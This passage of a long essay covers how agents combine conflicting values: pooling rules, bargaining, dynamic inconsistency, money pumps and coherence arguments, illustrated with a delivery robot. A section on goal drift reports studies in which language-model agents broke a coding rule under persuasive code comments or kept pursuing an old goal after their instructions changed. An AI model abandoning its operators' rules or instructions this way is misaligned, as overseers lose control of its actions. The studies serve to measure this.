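|---|---|---|---|
| Speed part alone | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Safety part alone | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Linear pool | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

Multiplying the parts' probabilities favours the middle route, which neither part rates very low, while averaging them favours the extremes. Multiplying also gives each part a near-veto over any route. If the safety part's probability for A fell from 0.1 to 0.001, with the difference going to B, A's combined probability would fall from 31% to 4% with multiplying (the logarithmic pool) but only from 35% to 30% with averaging (the linear pool).

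*Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) notes that logarithmic pooling satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives if each part does. Linear pooling may not, and it can even reverse the ranking of two options when a third is removed. With all three routes available, linear pooling gives A 35% and the middle route 30%. Without B, it gives A 46% and the middle route 54%. So linear pooling need not fit a fixed utility function, even when its weights are fixed.

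### One ranking, two utility scales

If a part's utility is its log-probability, the robot ranks routes by an equally weighted sum of the parts' utilities. The middle route has an average utility of −1.20, and A and B each have −1.41.

If each part's utility is the probability it assigns to a route, an equally weighted sum gives A and B 0.35 each and the middle route 0.30. The robot's ranking instead follows the product of the probabilities, which is 0.09 for the middle route and 0.06 for A and B. Before division by Z, the logarithmic pool is the weighted Nash product defined in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), with the disagreement point set to zero.

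Whether the middle route wins a simple sum depends on whether scores follow log-probabilities or probabilities. Suppose that, on the robot's usual scale, each part gives its favourite route a 10 and its least favourite a 4. Routes A and B then average 7 either way. If scores follow log-probabilities, the middle route gets 7.7 from each part and wins a simple sum. If they follow probabilities, it gets 6.4 from each part and resembles route C, which can win a bargain but not a weighted sum with non-negative weights.

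The bargaining description explains the ranking better than it explains the probabilities, because Nash bargainers may prefer a lottery, as *unpacking geometric rationality* notes. If each part's utilities are its probabilities, a coin toss between A and B gives each part an expected utility of 0.35, compared with 0.30 for the middle route and 0.33 for the robot's actual mix. Parts that could bargain over lotteries would therefore choose the coin toss.

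An agent that simply maximised the weighted sum wouldn't produce the robot's probabilities either, because it would always take the middle route. But Lee and colleagues show that the logarithmic pool minimises the weighted sum of its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergences from the parts. KL divergence measures how far one distribution departs from another. Minimising this sum is equivalent to maximising the weighted sum of expected log-probabilities plus a bonus for entropy, which measures how spread out the choices are.

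The same arithmetic can also be interpreted without any conflict between values. According to *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), logarithmic pooling on a yes-or-no question averages the strength of the experts' evidence. If one expert gives odds of 4 to 1 and another gives even odds, the pooled odds are 2 to 1. *Representing Aggregate Belief through the Competitive Equilibrium of a Securities Market* (2013) derives a logarithmic pool as the equilibrium price when traders with different beliefs bet on a single event.

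If the parts supply evidence, the right weights depend on where that evidence came from. *Dual Boundary Condition Inference* (2026) draws on work by Dietrich and List that recommends weights summing to one when experts share their information, and multiplying their probabilities without such weights when each has private information. Suppose two experts start from even odds and each reaches 4 to 1. The combined odds should still be 4 to 1 if they saw the same evidence, but 16 to 1 if they saw independent evidence.

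### Measuring utility separately

Engineers have an independent measure of a part's utility if they trained it on a known reward. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, consider language models that each learn from one reward, with a penalty for departing from a shared reference model. If the penalty is the usual KL divergence, the ideal result of training is

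P_i(y) proportional to P_ref(y) × exp(R_i(y) / β)

where y is a response, P_ref is the reference model, R_i is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Raising each model to its weight and multiplying the results gives P_ref(y) × exp(weighted sum of rewards / β), up to a constant. This is what ideal training on the weighted sum of rewards would have produced. If the rewards are the utilities, logarithmic pooling is therefore a weighted sum. *Step-level Denoising-time Diffusion Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (2026) proves a similar result for diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing noise.

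Other penalties require combining the models differently, so this conclusion depends on how training turned rewards into probabilities. In practice, Shi and colleagues pick one token at a time, which only approximates the result for whole responses. They tested the method on versions of Llama 2 (7B) trained separately for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. With equal weights, it achieved 12.8% more overall reward than averaging the models' parameters.

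The method also works with negative weights. A negative weight in a sum means avoiding whatever that reward favours, but in a bargain it would mean that the others benefit from making one party worse off, and that party would have no reason to agree.

A part's reward can differ sharply from its log-probability. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024) gives the formula for recovering it:

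R_i(y) = β × log(P_i(y) / P_ref(y)) + a constant

Suppose the robot's two parts both started from a reference model that chose A, the middle route and B with probabilities 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. If β is 1 and we leave out the constants, the speed part's reward is 1.10 for A and −0.69 for the other two routes, and the safety part's is 1.10 for B and −0.69 for the other two. The average reward is 0.20 for A and B but −0.69 for the middle route. Training halved both parts' probability of taking the middle route, which is still the most probable route in the pool only because the reference model gave it a probability of 0.6.

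Researchers have no separate list of rewards for an ordinary network's attention heads and neurons that they could compare with the logits, so they have to make an assumption about utility to judge whether these parts are bargaining.

### When does every part gain?

Lee and colleagues assume that a part's utility is its log-probability and ask when parts would benefit from forming a single agent. They treat each part as a subagent whose probabilities express its goals. The idea comes from active inference, a theory in which agents predict the outcomes they try to bring about. A part's gain from joining the others is

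gain_i = expected log P_i when the pool chooses − expected log P_i when part i chooses alone

A part gains if the pool tends to shift probability towards outcomes it already rates highly. The gain equals H(P_i) − H(P) − KL(P‖P_i), where H is entropy. Since KL divergence is never negative, a part can gain only if the pool's choices are less spread out than the part's own.

The robot's parts fail this test. The speed part gets an expected −0.90 when it chooses alone and −1.33 from the pool, a loss of 0.43, and the safety part loses the same amount. Changing the weights wouldn't help, because the parts rank the routes in opposite orders, and any weight on one makes the other worse off than it would be alone.

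The table compares this case with two others, all with equal weights.

| Probabilities of the two parts | Gains under logarithmic pooling | Gains under linear pooling |
|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) | −0.43, −0.43 | −0.45, −0.45 |
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4) | −0.25, +0.08 | −0.33, +0.06 |
| (0.90, 0.09, 0.01) and (0.90, 0.01, 0.09) | +0.04, +0.04 | −0.09, −0.09 |

With only two outcomes, two parts with different probabilities can never both gain. The pooled probability x of the first outcome always lies between the parts' own probabilities, x_1 and x_2, and part i's gain is

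(x − x_i) × log(x_i / (1 − x_i))

If both parts favour the same outcome, the pool's confidence falls between theirs, so one part loses and the other gains. If they favour different outcomes, both lose.

With linear pooling, not everyone can gain, no matter how many outcomes there are. The average of different distributions has more entropy than those distributions have on average, so the weighted average of everyone's gains is negative.

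With three or more outcomes, logarithmic pooling can benefit every part. In the last row of the table, both parts favour the first outcome but disagree about the second. Each part gives the other's second choice a low probability, which lowers that outcome's pooled probability, so the shared favourite rises from 90% to 94%.

Lee and colleagues also prove that for some groups, no set of non-negligible weights lets every part gain. In their example, each part is almost certain of a different outcome.

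### Are these gains from cooperation?

A part can gain on this measure without cooperating. In the last row of the table, the first part would gain 0.23, far more than the pool gives it, if it acted alone with logits twice as large. Lee and colleagues prove that any part with non-uniform probabilities gains from scaling up its logits in this way. A part's gain from the pool may therefore come entirely from choices being less random.

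Acting alone is also a demanding disagreement point, because a party that rejects a bargain doesn't usually get to decide everything by itself. Suppose instead that the robot's parts toss a coin for control if they can't agree. Each part then gains slightly from the logarithmic pool if utilities are log-probabilities (−1.33, compared with −1.35 from the coin toss), but loses slightly if utilities are probabilities (0.331, compared with 0.335).

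The result also depends on how we divide the network. Lee and colleagues prove that, if at least two weights are above zero, they can split any distribution with no zero probabilities into as many different parts as they like. The robot's pooled choices could equally come from parts with probabilities of about (0.35, 0.53, 0.12) and (0.2, 0.2, 0.6). We can also split a part that gains into smaller parts, one of which loses, without changing the network's output.

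Even the strength of a part's preferences depends on a convention, because the network's logits contain only the product w_i × log P_i(a). If we halve the speed part's weight to 0.25, its probabilities must become (0.78, 0.20, 0.02) to make the same contribution, and the part then looks more decisive but less influential.

Ren, Lee and Kondor, in *When Do Transformer Components Compose?*, tested whether the measure detects anything real in trained networks. They divided the components of three language models into groups and checked whether any group lost from pooling. Random divisions in which no group lost were common in Llama 3.1 (8B), rare in Pythia (1.4B) and absent in Gemma 2 (2B). A search algorithm found such a division in all but one of the conditions tested on trained models. Success rates fell sharply when they scrambled the models' parameters, so the measure detects structure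 that comes from training. They leave open whether that structure consists of subagents.

A high probability may be only a prediction. The heads in Pythia that raise the logit of "Rome" after a mention of the Colosseum could reflect an association between the two rather than a preference for Rome. Lee and colleagues say that the parts in their theory need not correspond to identifiable circuits or personas.

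### What context-dependent weights change

Lee and colleagues analyse a network's output one step at a time, with the weights fixed at that step. If the weights also stay fixed across contexts, the logarithmic pool has a fixed utility function whether we describe it as a weighted sum or a bargain. If the weights depend on context, neither description guarantees a fixed utility function. At a weight of 0.7 on the speed part, the robot favours A over the middle route by 43% to 37%. At 0.4, it favours the middle route over A by 38% to 26%. We could call this a change in how much speed matters or a change in the speed part's bargaining power.

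A change in weights can also turn a gain into a loss. When the two parts that share a favourite outcome have equal weights, both gain 0.04. If the context raises the first part's weight to 0.9, the first part gains 0.03 and the second loses 0.11. A party to a bargain could refuse those terms, but a part of a network cannot in this arithmetic, because its term stays in the sum.

Weights may also change without much effect on behaviour. Lee and colleagues use this to explain the "Waluigi effect", in which training a model to be helpful can make it easier to elicit the opposite. Suppose training increases the weight of a helpful persona, "Luigi", but the model's overall probabilities barely change. To cancel the increase, either a part that agrees with Luigi must lose weight or a part that opposes it, "Waluigi", must gain weight. This assumes the output stays nearly the same, which need not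 be true of training meant to change behaviour.

Lee and colleagues also prove that bringing out Waluigi and then suppressing it can reduce the probability of bad outcomes more than strengthening Luigi alone, for the same small KL divergence from the original model. The proof applies to small changes in probabilities. To use the result, an engineer would still have to find a direction in a real network that behaves like Waluigi.

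## What happens when the weights change between one decision and the next?

If the delivery robot's weights change between two decisions, it may spend resources undoing what it has just spent resources to do. Not every change of weights has this result. An agent with fixed weights can also abandon its plans, and sometimes an agent must change its weights to keep to a plan.

### Rejecting a plan without learning anything

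An agent is dynamically inconsistent when it later rejects a plan it had preferred, although it has learned nothing new. Suppose the robot gives speed a weight of 0.7 in the morning and plans to take route A at noon. If it finds ice at noon and takes route B, it is still consistent, as long as its morning plan was to take A unless there was ice. But if the weight falls to 0.4 only because the noon message lists accident records first, the robot drops a plan that it would have wanted in the morning to keep regardless of the list's order.

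The difference is what the agent would have chosen in advance for each situation that might arise. In *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, Pitis (2023) formalizes this as an axiom that an agent's preferences today about tomorrow's actions must match its preferences tomorrow.

### The swap loop

Suppose the dispatcher assigns the robot route B, and each change of route takes 1 point off both speed and safety. The weights sum to one, so a change lowers the robot's total score by 1 whatever the weights are. At a weight of 0.7, A leads B by 2.4 points, so the robot switches to A despite the deduction. At 0.4, B leads by 1.2 points, so it switches back. It is now on route B again, but its scores have fallen from (4, 10) to (2, 8), which is worse at every weight. If the messages keep alternating, each return to B lowers both scores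 by another 2 points.

This is a version of the money pump, an old argument against preferences that form a cycle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) illustrates it with Alex, who prefers computer A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a dollar for each trade up. After three trades, he has his original computer back and is three dollars poorer. Alex holds all three preferences at once, whereas the robot's ranking is consistent at any one time.

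The loop works only if the robot's weight moves far enough past the tie point, in both directions, for the favored option's lead to exceed the cost of a change each time. Someone must also control or predict the messages and offer the right swap each time, and the robot must not foresee that its weights will change.

A softmax robot is harder to exploit reliably. It accepts the first swap 80% of the time and the second 55% of the time, so it completes the loop in 44% of attempts. With a constant weight of 0.5, it would still complete the loop 7% of the time by chance.

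The loop is also a problem for Sher and McKenzie's defence of framing effects, which allows an agent to choose either way when neither option outranks the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives John Broome's example of Abraham, who must choose between obeying God and saving his son Isaac. If neither is better, Abraham may set out for the mountain to sacrifice Isaac, and he may turn back when he gets there. But turning back is worse than never setting out, because Isaac no longer trusts him. Similarly, if the robot's values allow any weight between 0.4 and 0.7, each swap is permissible, but together the swaps leave the robot worse off on both speed and safety.

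### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choosers

If the robot knows from the start that it will get both offers, first at a weight of 0.7 and then at 0.4, its choices depend on how it plans.

A naive chooser plans as if its present weights will last. A naive robot swaps to A, intending to keep it, and then swaps back. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, recommended "consistent planning", which means choosing the best plan among those one will actually carry out. The economist Peter Hammond later contrasted this sophisticated chooser with the naive one. A sophisticated robot predicts that it would swap back, so it doesn't swap to A. The philosopher Edward McClennen defended a third kind, the resolute chooser, who adopts a plan and sticks to it. A resolute robot swaps to A and turns down the offer to swap back.

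| Robot | Final route and scores | Total at w = 0.7 | Total at w = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | B after two swaps (2, 8) | 3.8 | 5.6 |
| Sophisticated | B with no swaps (4, 10) | 5.8 | 7.6 |
| Resolute | A after one swap (9, 3) | 7.2 | 5.4 |

The sophisticated robot does better than the naive one by both the earlier and the later weights. The resolute robot does best by the earlier weights but worst by the later ones, so whether it chose well depends on which weights count. It also needs some reason to refuse a swap that it would now prefer. An observer could describe that reason as another component value, a score for keeping to plans, which requires the robot to remember its plan.

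A sophisticated robot might also try to bind itself, as Ulysses did when he had his crew tie him to the mast. At a weight of 0.7, A after one swap is worth 1.4 points more than B, so the robot would sacrifice up to 1.4 points to make the swap irreversible.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that more elaborate money pumps work even on people who correctly predict every offer, if their preferences form a cycle at a single time. A robot whose weights depend on the menu can have such a cycle.

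### Fixed weights can be inconsistent too

Many agents care less about rewards that come later. With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 10%. An agent with one constant discount factor never changes its mind just because time passes, since the relative value of two future rewards stays the same as they approach.

This is no longer true of an agent that averages two values with different discount factors. Suppose the factors are 0.9 and 0.5 and both values always have equal weight. The agent can have a reward of 10 now or 13 one step later. The later reward is worth 13 × 0.7 = 9.1 on average, so the agent takes the 10. When the same pair is five steps further away, the averages are

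10 × (0.9⁵ + 0.5⁵) / 2 = 3.11

13 × (0.9⁶ + 0.5⁶) / 2 = 3.56

so the agent plans to wait for the 13. It abandons this plan when the smaller reward is one step away. Neither value has changed its mind, because the patient one always prefers 13 and the impatient one always prefers 10. But the impatient value gives almost no importance to anything five steps ahead, so the patient value decides the plan.

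The agent can lose a lot this way. In an example from Pitis, an agent chooses each day between work, which earns 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9, and play, which earns 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5. The total discounted reward is 3.00 for working forever, 1.00 for playing forever, and 3.20 for playing for one day and then working forever. The agent therefore plays today and plans to start work tomorrow. The next day it faces the same choice and makes the same plan, so it plays forever.

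These examples illustrate a general result. In *Collective Dynamic Choice*, Jackson and Yariv (2011) study groups whose members all receive the same stream of rewards but discount the future differently. They prove that any method of combining the members' utilities must be time-inconsistent if it is efficient and gives no one member complete control. A method is efficient if no other outcome would be better for one member without being worse for another. Adding up utilities always produces a present bias, an extra preference for immediate rewards like that of the agent who takes the 10. In laboratory experiments where people acted as "social planners", three quarters showed a present bias and fewer than 2% were time-consistent.

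In *Collective Time Preferences*, Jackson and Yariv apply the same reasoning to a single decision maker with several "personalities". The reasoning also applies to a network with several component values, if those values have different discount rates.

The conflict depends on the agent using the same rule at every date. *Collective intertemporal choice* distinguishes time consistency from time invariance. Preferences are time-consistent if a plan that is best at one date remains best at all later dates, and time-invariant if they don't change when every date moves by the same amount. For one person with a constant discount factor, the two properties can't be distinguished. An agent that averages two values with equal weights every day is time-inconsistent because it is time-invariant. To be consistent, it would have to use different weights on different days.

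### Changing the weights to keep a plan

Pitis works out what those weights must be. The argument assumes that each value, and the agent as a whole, maximises expected utility. It also assumes that the agent is indifferent between two prospects whenever all its values are. By a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, the agent's utility is then a weighted sum of the values' utilities. If the weights are fixed and the agent's own discount factor is γ, dynamic consistency requires

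w_1 × γ_1 = w_1 × γ and w_2 × γ_2 = w_2 × γ

If both values count for something, both must therefore have the discount factor γ. When their factors differ, no fixed weights will do.

The solution is to multiply each weight by its own value's discount factor after every step. Weights that start at 1 and 1 become 0.9 and 0.5 after one step, and about 0.59 and 0.03 after five. When the choice between 10 and 13 arrives, the agent scores them at 6.2 and 7.1, so it waits, as it had planned. In the work-and-play example, the agent plays for a day and then works, because a second day of play would lower the total from 2.70 to 2.68.

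The agent's rewards now depend on its history. Reinforcement learning usually assumes Markovian rewards, which depend only on the current state and action, but here the same day's play counts for less if it comes later. The agent can track the weights with one extra number per value, without remembering everything it has done. If those numbers are part of the state, a single fixed function again describes the agent's rewards. Pitis argues that the same problem and solution apply in practice to softmax agents that add up utilities.

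The agent is still carrying out its original plan as the patient value gains weight, though an observer might conclude that its priorities were drifting. The drawback is that the first day's weights determine everything afterwards. After 20 steps, the patient value counts about 127,000 times as much as the impatient one. Pitis calls this a first-period dictatorship and doubts that an agent's earliest preferences should control the distant future.

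The paper's compromise is "historical discounting", which lets old weights fade gradually. In its example, an agent starts out enjoying constant play and comes to prefer an occasional break. If past weights have no influence, the agent plays for five steps and then once every ten, which is worth 2.635 by the first day's standards. If each step keeps 90% of the inherited weights, the agent plays once, works for 14 steps and then plays once every ten, which is worth 3.105. Following the first day's plan forever is worth 3.200. The agent can therefore adopt its new preferences in the long run while losing little value by the first day's standards.

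### Shifting weight to the better predictor

Weights can also change consistently in response to what an agent observes. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, considers two parties who build a machine to act for both of them, but who disagree about what the machine will observe. If the machine's policy is efficient, each party judging by its own beliefs, then at every point the machine must maximise

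w_1 × P_1(observations) × E_1[U_1] + w_2 × P_2(observations) × E_2[U_2]

Here P_i(observations) is the probability that party i assigned in advance to the machine's observations, given its actions. E_i[U_i] is the utility that party i now expects. The weight therefore shifts towards the party that predicted the observations better.

For example, suppose the robot's speed and safety parts start with equal weights. The speed part assigns an 80% chance to the first traffic light being green, and the safety part assigns 20%. If the light is green, the weights become 4 to 1 in favour of speed, and the robot takes A, which scores 8.8 to B's 5.2. If it is red, the weights become 4 to 1 in favour of safety, and the robot takes B. If the same part did better on a second prediction with the same odds, the weights would become 16 to 1 in its favour.

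The traffic light gives the robot no information about which route is better. The weights shift because the two parts have in effect made a bet. Each part thinks it has an 80% chance of winning, which would give it a score of 10, and a 20% chance of losing, which would give it 4. Each therefore expects a score of 8.8, compared with 7 if the robot tossed a fair coin.

Critch uses a cake to show that fixed weights can't achieve this. Alice and Bob each get a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to their robot, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it sees red and to Bob when it sees green, each expects 27. With fixed weights, the robot either divides the cake, which gives each of them 20, or favours one person whatever colour it sees, which leaves the other expecting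 less than 27.

Changing weights don't make this robot inconsistent, because it would have chosen the same changes in advance. The proof uses an imaginary weighted coin toss that decides both whose beliefs are true and whose utility counts. The best policy is the one a single agent would follow if it didn't know how the coin landed and learned about it from each observation. If the parties have the same beliefs, the agent learns nothing about the coin from its observations, and the weights never change.

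The theorem doesn't determine what the initial weights should be. Ignoring one party completely can be efficient, and the theorem doesn't account for the disagreement point. Pitis objects that bargains of this kind lead to worse results overall when the machine knows more than the parties do, so it would be better to reconcile the parties' beliefs. In the cake example, the bet produces a total utility of 30 whatever colour the robot sees, while dividing the cake would produce 40.

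It would be hard to show that a network's weights follow this rule. Researchers would need to measure what its parts had predicted and find that the weights changed by the ratio the theorem requires. A message to which both parts had assigned the same probability shouldn't change the weights at all.

### Choosing for later selves

People often face decisions that will affect them after their values have changed. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) gives the example of Aneri, who must choose between becoming a police officer and becoming a conservation officer. She values conformity slightly more than self-direction, and conservation work would suit her. But police work would probably make her value conformity more, and with those new values she would be a little happier as a police officer than she would be as a conservation officer with her current values.

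Pettigrew proposes treating such a person as a group of past, present and future selves. The person uses their current beliefs but averages the selves' utilities:

U(outcome) = sum over i of α_i × U_i(outcome)

where α_i is the weight given to self i and the weights sum to one. Suppose the robot must choose a route at a speed weight of 0.7, but will drive it at 0.4. If both selves count equally, the combined weight is 0.55 and the robot takes A, by 7.3 to 6.7. If the later self counts three times as much, the combined weight is 0.475 and it takes B, by 7.15 to 6.85. Like any weighted sum, this needs a common scale.

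The result can also depend on how finely we describe the outcomes. In one of Pettigrew's examples, someone is deciding whether to adopt a child. Every self gives adopting a utility of 2 and not adopting a utility of 1, so adopting seems better. But the future parent will come to prefer an introverted or an extroverted child depending on which they think they have, and they may be wrong. If the outcomes distinguish the child's actual temperament, the combined value of adopting falls to 0. Pettigrew proposes describing outcomes in enough detail to include everything any of the selves will ever care about.

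The most direct objection is that the proposal leaves the weights open. Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, discusses Fernando, who can commit now to giving 10% of his pension to charity but knows he will later want to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. The theory recommends either choice, depending on the weights. Pettigrew suggests it is reasonable to give more weight to selves who share more of one's present memories and values, which supports committing to charity. But Burri points out that, by the same reasoning, Fernanda, who wants portraits now and will later want to give to charity, should commit to the portraits. One could add a rule that favours morally better values, but that rule would then decide the case.

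Giving more weight to nearby selves also brings back the swap loop, because which selves are nearby changes over time. Pettigrew accepts this but denies that it makes a person irrational. Someone who prefers a *Hamilton* ticket in the morning and an *In the Heights* ticket in the afternoon would pay to swap twice if given the chance, but that chance may never come up. Preferring *In the Heights* all day would prevent that loss. But if they could choose only once, in the morning, that constant preference would lead to a worse choice by their actual morning preferences.

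Pettigrew thinks incoherent probabilities are different because some coherent set always leads to better results on average across possible bets. That comparison judges the results by one fixed utility function, which a person whose values change doesn't have. This is a good reply to the claim that changing preferences are always irrational. But it doesn't defend the naive robot's behavior, because the robot could have kept a route that was better by both its earlier and its later weights.

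### Goal drift in language-model agents

Experiments on goal drift test whether language models keep to a goal during long tasks. In Arike, Donoway and colleagues' *Technical Report* (2025), four models managed a portfolio in a simulated stock market. Each model's system prompt contained its standing instructions, which were either to maximise profit or to minimise carbon emissions. Later messages and news articles contained arguments for the other goal but no orders to adopt it. The researchers ran each test with 20 random seeds. They scored drift from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), based on how much less of its budget a model invested in line with its goal than it did without this pressure.

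When the prompt simply stated the goal, final scores after 30 steps ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for emissions. Drift fell sharply when the prompt told the models to pursue only that goal. A harder test required the models to pursue profit temporarily and then return to reducing emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a profit phase of only 16 steps. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted in its purchases, even after 64 steps, though it sometimes failed to sell all of its old stocks.

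Imitation may explain much of this drift. Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with filler text of the same length, and most of the drift disappeared. When they instead replaced the model's own earlier replies with random strings, drift rose with the number of replaced replies. Random strings serve neither profit nor the environment, so a model that copies them has not simply moved weight from one goal to the other. However, most of the correlations supporting the imitation explanation were not statistically significant.

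In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the stock-market test with newer models and ten seeds. All the models except GPT-4o mini kept to the profit goal for 30 steps, with only minor fluctuations. The researchers then gave them the history of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, and let them continue it for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued to drift, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini returned to the original goal. Some other models recognised the right goal but pursued it poorly. In the tests with a temporary goal, for example, models often invested new money correctly but kept old stocks they should have sold.

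A model can also appear to drift because it sticks with an old goal for too long. In another test, Menon and colleagues changed the goal in the system prompt from profit to emissions after 15 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the version of Claude that reasons before answering usually switched. The models that kept pursuing profit failed to follow the new instructions, but they had not abandoned their earlier plan.

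*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of competing values. Three models each completed 12 programming tasks in a row under a rule that favoured one value over another. In some runs, comments in the code argued against the rule. Each condition had ten runs. When the rule put efficiency ahead of security and the comments argued for security, GPT-5 mini's violation rate rose from 0% to 100% by the ninth task, while Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 rarely broke the rule. Under pressure, GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 drifted towards privacy but hardly ever away from it, whereas Grok drifted away from it.

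This asymmetry suggests that the models give security and privacy weight in their own right, and that the comments trigger its effect on their behavior. But the comments also contain new information. One says that outside auditors have found a critical breach of data protection rules and that the company could face large fines. A model that believes this might have favored an exception to the rule if asked at the start. Saebo and colleagues also found rising violations in some runs without any adversarial comments, but a second model that read the transcripts found no sign that these were deliberate.

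Drift can be much smaller in ordinary conversation. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) measures how far simulated people move from the values they express in their first two conversations. By its strict measure, 1.9% of those played by GPT-4o drifted, as did 6.4% of those played by Gemma-4-E4B. Long exposure to one point of view seems to matter more. AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026) reports that Grok-4 changed its stance on more than a quarter of political questions after taking in 80,000 words of conservative political philosophy, with no prompt designed to sway it.

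*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) notes that evaluators still have no general criterion for goal drift, partly because agents are supposed to adapt their subgoals as they work. The definition of dynamic inconsistency suggests one. Before a task, researchers could ask a model what it should do if it finds a certain kind of comment, then compare its answer with what it does when it finds one. A model that planned to make an exception and made one would be following its plan. If it planned to keep to the rule but broke it, the researchers could rule out new information as the cause, provided the model had known everything in the comment beforehand.

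## Do learning and reflection push an agent towards fixed weights?

An agent whose weights shift for no good reason tends to waste things it values. Many AI researchers have argued that training, or the agent's own reflection, will therefore remove such shifts and leave something close to a fixed utility function. But many of these losses never occur during training, and an agent can avoid some of them without fixing its weights.

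### The argument from waste

The swap loop works only if someone offers the swaps, but shifting weights can be wasteful even when nobody exploits them. Suppose the delivery robot's weight on speed is 0.7 on days when the message lists travel times first and 0.4 when it lists accident records first, and both kinds of day are equally common. The robot can take route A (10 for speed, 4 for safety), route B (4, 10) or a new route G (7.5, 7.5). On travel-times days it takes A, which beats G by 8.2 to 7.5. On accident-records days it takes B, which beats G by 7.6 to 7.5. It therefore averages 7 for speed and 7 for safety. If it took G every day, it would average 7.5 for both.

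The robot ends up worse off because it trades speed for safety at two different rates. At a weight of 0.7, it will give up as much as 2.33 points of safety for a point of speed, but at 0.4 it will give up at most 0.67. It might give up 2 points of safety for a point of speed one day, then trade that point of speed back for 1 point of safety the next. With a constant weight of 0.5, it would always take G.

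This argument assumes that a point of safety is worth the same on both kinds of day. If the weights changed because of ice, safety might matter more on the icy days, and the averages would not show what the robot had gained. The argument therefore usually works against shifts caused by wording alone, but it may not work against shifts that track the state of the world.

AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) concludes that advanced AI systems need not be coherent, in the sense of satisfying the axioms of expected utility theory. It adds that they will probably face some pressure towards coherence if they are at least slightly goal-directed to begin with. Most of the disagreement is about how strong that pressure is.

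### What coherence theorems prove

*Math for AI safety* (2026) restates the usual case, which combines a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern with the money-pump argument against cyclic preferences. They proved that an agent can be represented as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences over lotteries are complete and transitive and satisfy independence and continuity. Independence means that if the agent prefers X to Y, it still does when each is mixed with the same chance of Z. Continuity means that if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and another is worse.

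A widely discussed post, *there are no coherence theorems*, points out that neither this theorem nor the similar theorems of Savage and of Bolker and Jeffrey mention losses. The complete class theorem does concern policies that do worse than an alternative in some circumstances and better in none, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. The link between the axioms and losses comes from money-pump arguments, which depend on assumptions about how the agent plans. Critics of the post object that the theorems do describe a kind of coherence, but that is mostly a dispute about the word "coherence".

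The post concentrates on completeness. An agent may be unable to rank a Fabergé egg against its lost wedding album, even when a dollar is added to the egg. If it were indifferent between the egg and the album, it would prefer the egg with the dollar. An agent that can't rank them could swap the egg plus a dollar for the album, then the album for the egg alone, and end up a dollar poorer. To prevent this, the post proposes a policy of never choosing an option that the agent likes less than one it has already turned down.

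In the swap loop, this policy would protect a robot whose values allow any weight on speed between 0.4 and 0.7. Once it has swapped from B to A, at (9, 3), it won't swap back to B at (2, 8), which is worse at every weight than the B it turned down. The robot doesn't have to act against its preferences, because its values don't rank (9, 3) against (2, 8). The post proves that an agent following this policy never has to act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming and it can predict its own later choices.

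A robot whose weight actually falls to 0.4 could follow the policy only by acting against its new preference, much as a resolute chooser does. The post's reply therefore works for an undecided agent, but not for one that keeps changing its mind.

### What training leaves in place

Training penalises only the losses that occur in training, and it can reward shifts in weights that cause losses later. Suppose the road is icy half the time, the robot can't see it, and the dispatcher lists accident records first whenever there is ice. The designer rewards the robot using a weight on speed of 0.7 on dry roads and 0.4 on ice. If only A and B are available, a robot that follows the order of the list earns 7.9 per trip, while one that always takes A earns 7.3, so training teaches the robot to respond to the order.

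If a new dispatcher then lists the records in random order, the robot earns only 7.0 by following the list, while always taking A would still earn 7.3. The habit is now a mistake, but training is over. Adding the swap loop to training would help only if the loop were common enough. A loop that loses the robot 2 points once in a thousand trips lowers its average by 0.002 points per trip, far less than the 0.6 it gains by following the list.

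Some shifts in weights are useful in every environment the agent is likely to meet. On the AI safety podcast AXRP, Quintin Pope describes an experiment in which researchers sprayed very salty water into rats' mouths. The rats hated it and avoided the sprayer. When the researchers injected them with a compound that mimics severe salt deprivation, the rats went straight to the sprayer and tried to get salt water from it, although it had never rewarded them. Evolution has selected strongly against waste, and it produced a weight on salt that changes with the body's needs. A fixed utility function can still describe the rats if it takes their salt level as an input. Weights that depend on rival options can also protect a decision against noise, though they occasionally produce cyclic preferences.

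Removing every inconsistency would also take a lot of computing power. *Math for AI safety* describes the classical picture's assumption of unlimited computing power as a serious drawback, since the agent must update its beliefs exactly and search an exponentially large set of possible futures. An agent with limited resources may do better to tolerate inconsistencies that rarely matter. Company boards that decide by majority vote can prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, even if every director's preferences are consistent, yet such companies survive in competitive markets.

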